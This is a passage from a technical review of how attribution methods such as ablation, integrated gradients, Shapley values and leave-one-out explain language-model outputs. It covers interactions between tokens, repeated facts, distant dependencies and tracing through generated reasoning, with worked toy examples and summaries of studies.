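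Brom proposed the Bayesian model, which failed a criterion that Brom had set before looking at the test data. Rounding is a plausible cause of the failure, though Brom did not test this. When the full text and most of its shortened versions all score 1.00, the data show that the log-odds are high but not how high, so they give little information about how two words combine.

Brom also found that single words and pairs can be enough to predict a language model's outputs even when larger interactions are present. A model with one coefficient for each word and one for each pair, fitted to the outputs of all combinations, explained a median of 86 to 93 per cent of their variance. But adding up the exact main effects and pairwise $J$ values, without the larger interactions, predicted the outputs worse than using their average. The Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor scores for the three-word idiom showed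 the same contrast on a small scale.

This is the most direct recent test of whether black-box methods can detect redundancy, and two such methods passed. It gives no evidence on gradient methods because Brom did not include one, although Laya's weights are available.

### Explanations with pairs and spans

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes explanations that highlight single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans. In one example, a model has to check a claim about the Rodney King riots against a passage of evidence. A token explanation might highlight "Rodney" and "California". A pair explanation could link "USA" in the claim to "California" in the evidence, and a span explanation could link "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County". Sun argues that single tokens cannot capture such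 correspondences.

The experiments come from *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024), an earlier paper that the thesis reprints. The paper compares the three types of explanation on BERT and BART, two older transformers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another (the SNLI dataset) or whether evidence supports a claim (FEVER). Each type had three versions, based on Shapley values, attention weights or integrated gradients. The spans came from an algorithm that finds clusters in the network of token pairs.

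With two models, two datasets and three versions, there were 12 comparisons on each test:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing the highlighted tokens changes the prediction | Tokens best in 7, token pairs in 5 |
| Keeping only the highlighted tokens preserves the prediction | Spans best in 7, tokens in 3 |
| The explanation helps a second model predict the first model's answer | Spans best in 9 |

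In the third test, span explanations improved the second model's predictions by up to 7.9 F1 points. Pairs and spans also better matched the words people had marked as important. Sun and colleagues suggest that spans benefit from being coherent phrases but include words that contribute little to the prediction, which would explain why they did worse when the test removed the highlighted text.

None of this tests whether the pairs interact. For a fair comparison, the researchers broke each pair or span into its tokens and removed or kept the same number of distinct tokens for every type, which discards the links between tokens. An explanation that correctly reports an interaction between two tokens therefore gets the same score in the first two tests as one that lists those tokens separately.

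The human annotations include links between words, but these are links that people consider relevant, and a model could reach the same answer without using them. One of the three versions also scored pairs by attention weights, which do not measure interactions. The results therefore support presenting explanations as spans, especially to someone who wants to anticipate a model's answer, but they do not show that token scores miss joint effects.

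### IG and ablation on recent models

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield et al., 2026) directly compares IG and ablation on two recent models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. It examines how a hint in the prompt affects a model's reasoning. The models judged complex ethical situations, and the hint suggested that the person who described the situation was in the wrong.

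The procedure was as follows:

1. Keep the model's response fixed, and calculate the probabilities of the next token at every position, with and without the hint.
2. Train a small network that adds a vector, called an edit, to the model's internal state at each position. The edits should make the probabilities for one prompt resemble those for the other.
3. Use IG with 16 steps to divide the resulting improvement among the edits. The baseline is no edit at any position.
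4. Set one edit to zero at a time and measure how much of the improvement disappears.

For each response, Im and colleagues compared the two measures on the five edits with the largest IG scores and five others chosen at random. The median rank correlation was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. Edit size alone gave weaker correlations of 0.36 and 0.53, so IG provided information beyond edit size.

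Under the theory from earlier sections, if the edits acted independently, exact IG and ablation would give every edit the same score, and the correlation would be 1. A lower value suggests that the edits interact and that the methods divide their interactions differently. Errors from using only 16 steps could also lower the correlation, and Im and colleagues did not try to separate the two causes.

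The correlations may also overstate how well the methods agree on a typical edit. Mixing the five strongest edits with five random ones spreads the scores widely, which makes the ranking easier to reproduce than one of ten similar edits. Even so, IG and ablation evidently agree substantially here, though far from completely.

This comparison does not apply directly to input tokens, because IG has no natural path or baseline for them. In the model's internal space, shrinking an edit gradually to zero gives a natural path, and the unedited model is the baseline. The edits also reproduced the hint's effect imperfectly. For DeepSeek, they removed 47.8 per cent of the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

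### Which source did the answer come from?

Sun and colleagues' 2025 evaluation of context use, which the thesis also reprints, measures explanations using questions whose answers show where the model got its information, rather than by deletion. For example, a passage falsely places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it relied on memory. Other prompts contain two passages with competing answers.

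The benchmark covered four datasets and five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters: GPT2-XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models. It compared single-token ablation, IG, attention weights and a new method called MechLight. MechLight finds the attention head that contributes most to the model's answer relative to the competing one, and uses that head's attention weights as scores.

One test measured how much the five highest scores in the passage reduced uncertainty about the source of the answer. With a single passage that contradicted the model's memory, ablation reduced this uncertainty by about 20 per cent in half of the combinations of model and dataset, compared with about 17 per cent for MechLight and about 9 per cent for IG and attention. With two passages, MechLight reduced it by about 25 per cent and ablation by 18 per cent, while IG and attention again reduced it by less.

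On this evidence, removing tokens was more useful than IG for identifying the source of an answer, but two details of the comparison are reasons for caution. IG used only 10 steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary, so a rough approximation could explain some of its poor performance. MechLight had an advantage because the researchers chose its attention head according to whether the answer came from the passage or from memory, then tested whether the scores reveal that same fact.

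Ablation's results also varied widely between models and datasets. Sun and colleagues suggest that replacing a token can create unfamiliar text, and that small changes can set off interactions that change the answer unpredictably. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the benchmark did not test it. The researchers could have tested it by removing pairs of tokens and comparing the joint effect with the separate effects. The benchmark shows which ranking best locates the source, but none of its measures depends on whether tokens interact.

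### Jacobian Scopes

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) returns to gradients, but without IG's path from a baseline. It measures how strongly a very small change to each token's embedding could affect the output. The score for token $t$ is

$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert$$

where $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of the model's final internal state with respect to the token's embedding, and $v$ is a direction in the space of final states. (This $J_t$ is unrelated to the interaction effect $J(S)$.) The choice of $v$ determines what the score explains:

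- **Semantic Scope** explains the logit of one chosen word.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small change most alters the whole distribution over next tokens.
- **Temperature Scope** explains how confident the model is, meaning how sharply the distribution peaks.

All three methods need only one backward pass. The evaluation used six models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families and two datasets, LAMBADA and IWSLT2017. In 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, Fisher and Temperature Scope did better than established gradient methods in token ablation tests.

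The small test functions suggest why the gradient at the real input should do well in tests based on ablation. For AND, OR and XOR, the gradient there is 1, 0 and −1 for each token, which equals the ablation score. The two match for any function that is linear in each token when the others are fixed. Both describe a token's effect while all the others are present, whereas IG averages over points where the others are partly missing. Real language models are not linear in their embeddings, so the agreement will be less exact, but ablation tests still favour methods that measure a token's effect at the real input.

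The same reasoning implies that these scores share ablation's main weakness. In OR, the slope for each token is zero at the full input, so two interchangeable tokens would both look unimportant. The scores are also never negative, so they do not show whether a token raises or lowers the output.

In one example, Semantic Scope attributes the prediction "conservative" to the two tokens "the South". This does not show that the tokens have a joint effect, because the method scores each token separately and both scores could be high even if the model simply added their effects. Like the benchmark of context use, this example compares rankings and does not test for interactions.

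### Deletion as a yardstick

Many comparisons of attribution methods remove the highest-ranked tokens and measure how far the output falls. This test favours single-token ablation, at least at the first step. A token's ablation score is the fall in output when that token alone is removed, so no other method can pick a first token that lowers the output more.

The advantage can disappear at the next step. Consider two invented functions, each with four tokens and an output of 5 when all are present:

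- **Redundant tokens:** 3 points if token 1 or token 2 is present, plus 1 point each for tokens 3 and 4.
- **Idiom:** 3 points if tokens 1, 2 and 3 are all present, plus 2 points for token 4.

For the redundant function, ablation gives scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1, and IG gives 1½, 1½, 1 and 1. For the idiom, ablation gives 3, 3, 3 and 2, and IG gives 1, 1, 1 and 2. The table shows how far the output falls as we remove tokens in the order each method ranks them.

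| Function | Ranking | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant tokens | Ablation | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Redundant tokens | IG | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Idiom | Ablation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Idiom | IG | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Ablation does better than IG on both functions when one token is removed, but worse on both when two or three are removed. For the idiom, the second and third words removed under the ablation ranking no longer matter once the first is gone. The result of a deletion test therefore depends on how many tokens it removes, even with the same model and scores.

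The test, like ablation, can miss the importance of redundant tokens. In the first function, tokens 1 and 2 carry most of the information, but a ranking that starts with token 1 looks worthless after one removal. With ten interchangeable tokens, the test would show no effect until it had removed all ten, so a method that correctly ranked them first would do badly if the test stopped earlier. Tests that keep only the top tokens tend to favor rankings that put redundant tokens first. For the redundant function, keeping the top token of the IG ranking gives an output of 3, compared with 1 for the ablation ranking.

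Measurements on real models show that ablation does not always give the best order for removing words, even though it scores words by removing them. Brom compared each method's order of removal with every possible order for the same text and recorded the percentage of orders it beat. The exact Shapley order did better than the ablation order in all six cases, by 5 to 23 percentage points. For Jev, ablation averaged 71 to 75 per cent and the Shapley order 94 to 96. Part of the gap for Jev comes from rounding, which left most words with an ablation score of exactly zero, so their order depended on how ties were broken.

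This seems to conflict with the earlier comparison, in which Enguehard's Sequential Integrated Gradients, whose word scores equal ablation scores, usually beat IG. IG may have lost on the film reviews because its path passes through points between tokens. Exact Shapley values also divide interactions among the words, but they do not depend on such points. If the path explains IG's loss, dividing interactions can improve a ranking for deletion. Checking this would require comparing all three methods on the same model, which no study in this section does.

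Deletion tests also share ablation's problem with damaged text. Sun and colleagues' benchmark of context use avoids this in its main tests, but it leaves open how well deletion tests predict practical usefulness. The researchers find it surprising that IG and attention perform poorly despite their high scores on deletion tests. This is difficult to reconcile with their later remark that the better performance of ablation and MechLight confirms a possible link between the two kinds of test.

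Deletion can still provide evidence of interactions if the test compares the effect of removing tokens jointly with the effects of removing them separately, or if it measures how well an explanation predicts the output for new combinations of tokens, as in the evaluation of SPEX. For the redundant function, an explanation that includes the interaction between tokens 1 and 2 can predict the output for all combinations, but a list of single-token scores cannot, because the effect of token 1 depends on whether token 2 is present.

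## Dependencies between distant tokens

Long texts are difficult for ablation and integrated gradients (IG) because they repeat facts, spread evidence over hundreds of words and often include text that the model wrote itself. Distance alone does not make either method fail. A distant token need not interact with any other, as in the earlier example of a patient's name in a medical file.

### Distance in the formulas

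Suppose a contract states its notice period once, 10,000 tokens before a question about it. The model gives the correct answer, "90", a probability of 0.95, which falls to 0.05 when a blank replaces the number, so the number's ablation score is 0.90. If nothing else in the contract affects the answer, IG also gives the number 0.90, by completeness. Neither formula contains the token's position, so the scores would be the same if the number were in the last sentence and the model used it equally well.

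Tokens can interact even when they are far apart. If one chapter names a play's author and another gives the author's birthplace, a model may need both facts to answer where the playwright was born. Removing either fact then lowers the output by the full joint effect, however many pages separate them.

A model may use a fact better in some positions than in others, and when it overlooks a fact, a score near zero for that fact is correct. *LongCrafter* (2026) reports retrieval tests with the relevant document at positions from 1 to 20. Models trained on LongCrafter's data found it almost every time, but the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on another dataset dropped to about 40 per cent as the document moved later. Distance cannot explain the drop, because the answer comes after all the documents and later documents were therefore closer to it.

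### Repeated facts

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often long documents repeat facts and how the repetition affects attribution. In one report, the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

For 19.5 per cent of 154 test questions about long PDFs, a copy of a fact needed for the answer appeared outside the location that the benchmark lists as the source. Among questions about financial reports, the share was 53 per cent. A language model did the labelling, and two human reviewers who rechecked a sample found that it had missed some copies. Correcting for this raises the overall rate to roughly 30 per cent, though the correction is based on few questions.

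For a separate set of facts, the researchers gave four models six pages that included both the listed source and a copy. They masked either the source alone or every known instance of the fact, and counted how many of the originally correct answers stayed correct:

| Model | Answers tested | Correct with the source masked | Correct with all instances masked | Dependence missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
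| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% |

The last column gives the share of answers that held when one instance of the fact was masked but failed when all instances were masked. Masking only one region would suggest that the model did not need the fact for these answers. Random masks of the same area changed at most about 10 per cent of answers, so the loss of text alone does not explain the result.

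Yuan, Yao and colleagues distinguish three easily confused questions. Masking one region shows whether the model needs that region to answer, and masking every instance of a fact shows whether it needs the fact. Neither test shows which copy of the fact the model used. A score of zero for the chart on page 7 therefore means that the model doesn't need the chart, but it may still need the fact the chart contains.

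To mask every copy, an analyst first has to find them all. An automatic detector closed 78 per cent of the gap between masking the source alone and masking all annotated copies. It still missed many copies, and its recall for whole documents fell short of the target the researchers had set in advance.

They also tested ContextCite, which removes random parts of the text and fits a linear model to the results. When the document contained a copy of the source, the source scored about a third of what it did without one, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The source and its copies together scored about as much as a single source without copies. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide credit similarly for an OR function, where either input alone is enough to produce the output.

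DocAttriBench creates its answer key by masking one page element at a time and choosing the element whose removal makes the answer least likely. It discards ambiguous cases, and it retained 68 per cent of the questions without a copy but only 37 per cent of those with one. A benchmark built this way may overstate how well single removals work, because it contains fewer of the cases in which they are least reliable. The evidence is only a correlation, because the researchers did not have the filtering logs and did not check that every question had been a candidate.

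Each masking percentage in the table comes from 25 to 32 answers, and the researchers chose inputs that contained a copy, so 41 to 56 per cent is not the error rate for documents in general. InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 Sol also failed a validity check because too many of their answers survived when the only known source was masked. In most of those cases the fact was still visible elsewhere, so the answers survived both masks and made the missed dependence look smaller.

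A model can also produce the same output from memory after a source is removed. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores to distinguish outputs based on a passage from those based on memory. With $k$ passages, its rule counts a passage as a source if it receives at least $1/k$ of the total positive score, and otherwise attributes the output to memory. This rule can fail when two passages state the same fact. Removing either one leaves the other available, so both score zero, and the output is attributed to memory even if the model didn't already know the fact.

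### Evidence spread over many words

Some conclusions depend on hundreds of words that each contribute very little. Suppose a model reads a long file and judges whether a customer is dissatisfied. It answers "yes" with a probability of 0.9, or 0.1 if 200 relevant words are blank. Each word adds 0.004 and no words interact. The words form ten sentences of 20 words each, in two passages of 100 words each. An analyst who sees only the model's text samples 100 answers for each prompt:

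| Part removed | Fall in probability | Standard error of the measured fall |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.004 | 0.043 |
| One sentence | 0.08 | 0.049 |
| One passage | 0.4 | 0.058 |

With 100 answers for each prompt, the effect of a word is about a tenth of its standard error, so the analyst cannot detect it. Reducing the standard error to half the effect would take about 46,000 answers for each prompt, or more than nine million for all 200 words. The effect of a passage is seven times its standard error with 100 answers.

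Gradients don't solve this problem, because IG would give each of the 200 words the same score of 0.004 that an analyst with exact probabilities would measure by ablation. A ranking of single words would still place an unrelated word with a score of 0.02 above all of them, so the analyst should compare whole sentences or passages.

IG scores for the words in a passage can simply be added up. Adding up ablation scores is safe only if the passage's words do not interact. For a passage $G$, the ablation theorem gives

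$$\sum_{i\in G} A_i - A_G = \sum_{|S\cap G|\ge 2} \big(|S\cap G|-1\big)\,J(S)$$

The right-hand side contains only interactions that involve at least two members of the passage. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) compared the two terms on the left for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using sentences as the units and paragraphs as the groups. On HotpotQA, the sum of the sentence scores correlated at 0.97 with the score for removing the whole paragraph.

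Interactions between sentences in the same paragraph may therefore be small or cancel out, although a high correlation does not prove that the two quantities are equal. The test cannot detect an interaction between a sentence in the paragraph and one outside it, because it drops out of the formula. HotpotQA's questions require facts from different articles, so many of the expected interactions are of this kind.

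### The cost of leave-one-out over long texts

Leave-one-out requires a lot of computation for long texts. For a text of 1,000 sentences with 20 tokens each, the model has to run 1,000 times on almost 20,000 tokens, or about 20 million tokens in total. Liu and colleagues combine several ways to reduce this computation.

The model can reuse its calculations for all the text before the removed sentence, because a transformer of this kind processes each token using only the tokens before it. This saves about half of the computation in theory, and in measurements it made the process about 1.6 times faster. The saving is smaller for sentences far from the end of the text, because removing one means recalculating almost everything after it.

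The analyst can also start by removing whole paragraphs, one at a time. If the text has 100 paragraphs, this takes 100 runs, or about 2 million tokens. The analyst then keeps the ten highest-scoring paragraphs and removes their 100 sentences one at a time from this shortened text, which adds about 200,000 tokens. The total is about a ninth of the tokens needed to remove each sentence from the full text.

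A smaller model of the same family can also reduce computation by estimating how likely the larger model's response is with and without each sentence. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model. The small model can also select the most promising sentences for the large model to rescore.

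Together, these methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. Liu and colleagues report that attribution could then take a thirtieth of the time it takes to generate the response. For the same text, IG with 50 steps would process about a million tokens forward and a million backward, and would score every token separately. IG therefore takes less compute than exact leave-one-out on sentences, but more than the fastest approximations.

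The researchers judged these approximations by how well they recovered the sentences with unusually high leave-one-out scores, so an approximation can do well and still have the faults of leave-one-out. Removing paragraphs first can make the problem of redundancy worse, because the method may discard two paragraphs that state the same fact before it examines any sentences. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) is more theoretical and examines how many model calls are enough to approximate all leave-one-out scores with a guarantee, if the model is sufficiently stable.

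### Information carried forward by generated text

A model that reasons step by step often copies facts from the prompt into its response and then works from the copy. Suppose the prompt says Ana's locker number is 14 and her code is twice that number. The model writes, "Her locker number is 14, so her code is 28." An analyst then replaces the 14 in the prompt with a blank. The probabilities below are invented, and we assume the blank doesn't affect the other words of the response.

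| Target | Probability with 14 in the prompt | Probability without it | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "28", with the earlier response fixed | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| "14" in the response | 0.99 | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| The whole response | 0.97 | 0.02 | 3.9 |

If the analyst explains only the final answer, the number in the prompt gets a score of zero, because the 14 that the model wrote earlier is still in its context. But the model probably would not have written 14 without the number in the prompt.

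IG does not solve this problem. Let $s$ be the number in the prompt and $r$ its copy in the response, and suppose that either is enough for the answer:

$$F = s + r - sr$$

The slope with respect to $s$ is $1 - r$. The copy stays in place along the whole path, so $r = 1$ and the slope is always zero. IG therefore loses its usual advantage with redundant tokens here. If the response tokens also started from the baseline, IG would give each copy ½, so half of the credit would go to the model's own words.

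Explaining the whole response restores the score of the number in the prompt. But the whole response includes every choice of wording, so a source may receive a high score for influencing the style without affecting the conclusion. Alternatively, the analyst can let the model write new responses to the altered prompt and compare only the final answers. This measures the effect most users care about, but it requires many sampled responses.

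### Tracing an answer through the reasoning

Several recent methods keep the response fixed and trace influence backwards. In the example, suppose that 0.8 of the support for "28" comes from the 14 in the response and 0.2 from the word "twice" in the prompt. All of the support for the 14 in the response comes from the 14 in the prompt. Multiplying along the path gives the 14 in the prompt a score of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, although its direct score is zero.

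Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use this idea in a method called CAGE. It builds a graph that links each generated token to the prompt and all earlier generated tokens, with the influences on each token adding up to 1. They report average improvements of up to 40 per cent in how faithfully the scores reflect the model's behaviour.

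According to the summary of *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026), older tools often credit the model's intermediate reasoning instead of the original input, as in the locker example. The paper introduces FlashTrace, which repeats the attribution. It first scores the tokens that influenced the answer, then does the same for the reasoning tokens that received credit, and so on back towards the prompt. Even one repetition improved the results, and FlashTrace was more than 130 times faster than existing methods.

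A limited number of steps can still miss evidence that reaches the answer by many weak routes. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, address this with VTRACE, a method for models that process both images and text. They calculate a matrix $W$ of direct influences between tokens, scaled so that the largest is 1, and add up every possible path:

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

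Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ sets the weight of longer paths. The entries of $W^2$ give the combined strength of all two-step paths, the entries of $W^3$ give the combined strength of all three-step paths, and so on. The sum ends because a token can influence only later tokens.

Suppose that $\gamma = 1$ and a source token reaches the answer through ten reasoning tokens, with an influence of 0.3 on each link. Each path contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so counting only the strongest path gives 0.09, while summing all ten gives 0.9. In one of the paper's examples, the important part of an image was a police officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked it 164th of 176 image patches, the strongest path ranked it 51st, and the sum over all paths ranked it 2nd.

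Yuan, Wang and colleagues report 18 per cent lower deletion scores for VTRACE across six visual reasoning benchmarks, where lower is better. VTRACE calculates direct influences from attention rather than by removing sources, and it keeps only positive values, so it cannot show that a source counted against the answer.

Tracing does not measure interactions either. If two sources each lead to one reasoning step, the sources can get equal path scores whether the answer needs both steps or only one. VTRACE runs the model with the image masked, the text masked, and both masked. These runs and the original are enough to calculate the interaction between the whole image and the whole text, but VTRACE uses them only to divide the joint effect equally.

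*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the original prompt with one in which end-of-text markers replace all the tokens to be explained, then divides the change in the response's log-probability among those tokens. Where two quantities multiply inside the model, it splits their joint effect equally between them, so it also reports no separate interactions.

Researchers tested how much of the annotated evidence each method found on Qwen3-8B. One of the methods was perturbation, which scores tokens by altering the input. Some tasks asked for several facts hidden among distractors, and evidence counted as found if it was in the top-scoring 10 per cent of tokens. In the variable-tracking tasks, the model had to follow a chain of assignments.

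| Task | Perturbation | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden facts | 39% | 46% | 67% |
| 4 hidden facts | 9% | 40% | 47% |
| 8 hidden facts | 1% | 8% | 14% |
| Variable tracking, average | 30% | 77% | 88% |

All three methods found a smaller share as the number of facts grew. The fixed limit of 10 per cent may explain part of the decline, since eight facts take up more tokens than two. One would expect the large gap in variable tracking if generated text hides the original sources, but the test did not isolate this cause. IG was not among the seven methods compared.

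### Shifted positions and blended tokens

Deleting a 300-token passage moves the text after it 300 tokens closer to the text before it. If the model's use of a fact depends on its position, this shift may change the output even when the passage is irrelevant. The effect should hardly matter when deleting a single token. For a long passage, the analyst can avoid the shift by substituting neutral text of the same length. The end-of-text markers in DeltaTrace also preserve the positions, although a long run of them is an unusual input.

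IG keeps every token in its position but blends all of them with the baseline at once. In a long text with many redundant tokens, almost the whole change in output can happen close to the baseline. Suppose that a document has 100 French words and any one of them is enough for a classifier to detect French. Along IG's path, the output is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^{100}$$

The output reaches half of its final value at $\alpha = 0.007$. With 20 evenly spaced steps, the first measurement is at $\alpha = 0.05$, where the output has almost stopped changing. The IG scores then add up to 0.03 instead of 1, and even with 300 steps they add up to only 0.84. Checking completeness would reveal the error, and using more steps near the baseline would correct it.

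### Measured accuracy by distance

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, measured how well leave-one-out works at different distances in records of AI agents. Each record is a series of steps, such as user messages, tool results and the agent's own replies. Annotators, assisted by a language model, marked one earlier step as the main cause of the agent's action. The table shows how often leave-one-out ranked that step first:

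| Behaviour | Cause in the previous step | Cause further back |
|---|---|---|
| Action that served the user's task | 100% | 12% |
| Unsafe action | 85% | 37% |
| Safety refusal | 95% | 45% |

Factors other than distance may explain the large decline. When the cause is further back, there are more steps to choose from, and the steps in between may repeat or carry out the original instruction. The perfect score in the first row comes from records in which only a system message and the user's instruction preceded the action. Human or machine judgement determined which step was marked as the cause, and that step may not be the one with the largest effect on the action's probability.

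Results from a second method support the idea that later steps can substitute for the original instruction. This method adds the steps in order and measures how much each one raises the probability of the action, so an instruction receives credit before any later step can repeat it. When an action served the user's task and its cause was distant, this method identified the cause correctly 47 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for leave-one-out. But leave-one-out did better at both distances for unsafe actions and refusals, so repetition cannot explain the whole decline.

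Chen and colleagues measured distance in steps, and a single step can contain one sentence or several pages. Their results therefore do not show how accuracy changes with the number of tokens.

None of the studies in this section measures how IG's accuracy varies with the distance between tokens, and such a measurement may not exist. *TracLLM* (2025) found that gradients can be too noisy to trace an output to its source in a long context, but it used plain gradients, without the baseline and path that IG uses. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* applies IG to long reasoning to select the parts most useful for training. Better training results would show that the scores are useful for this purpose, but not that they are equally accurate for near and distant tokens.
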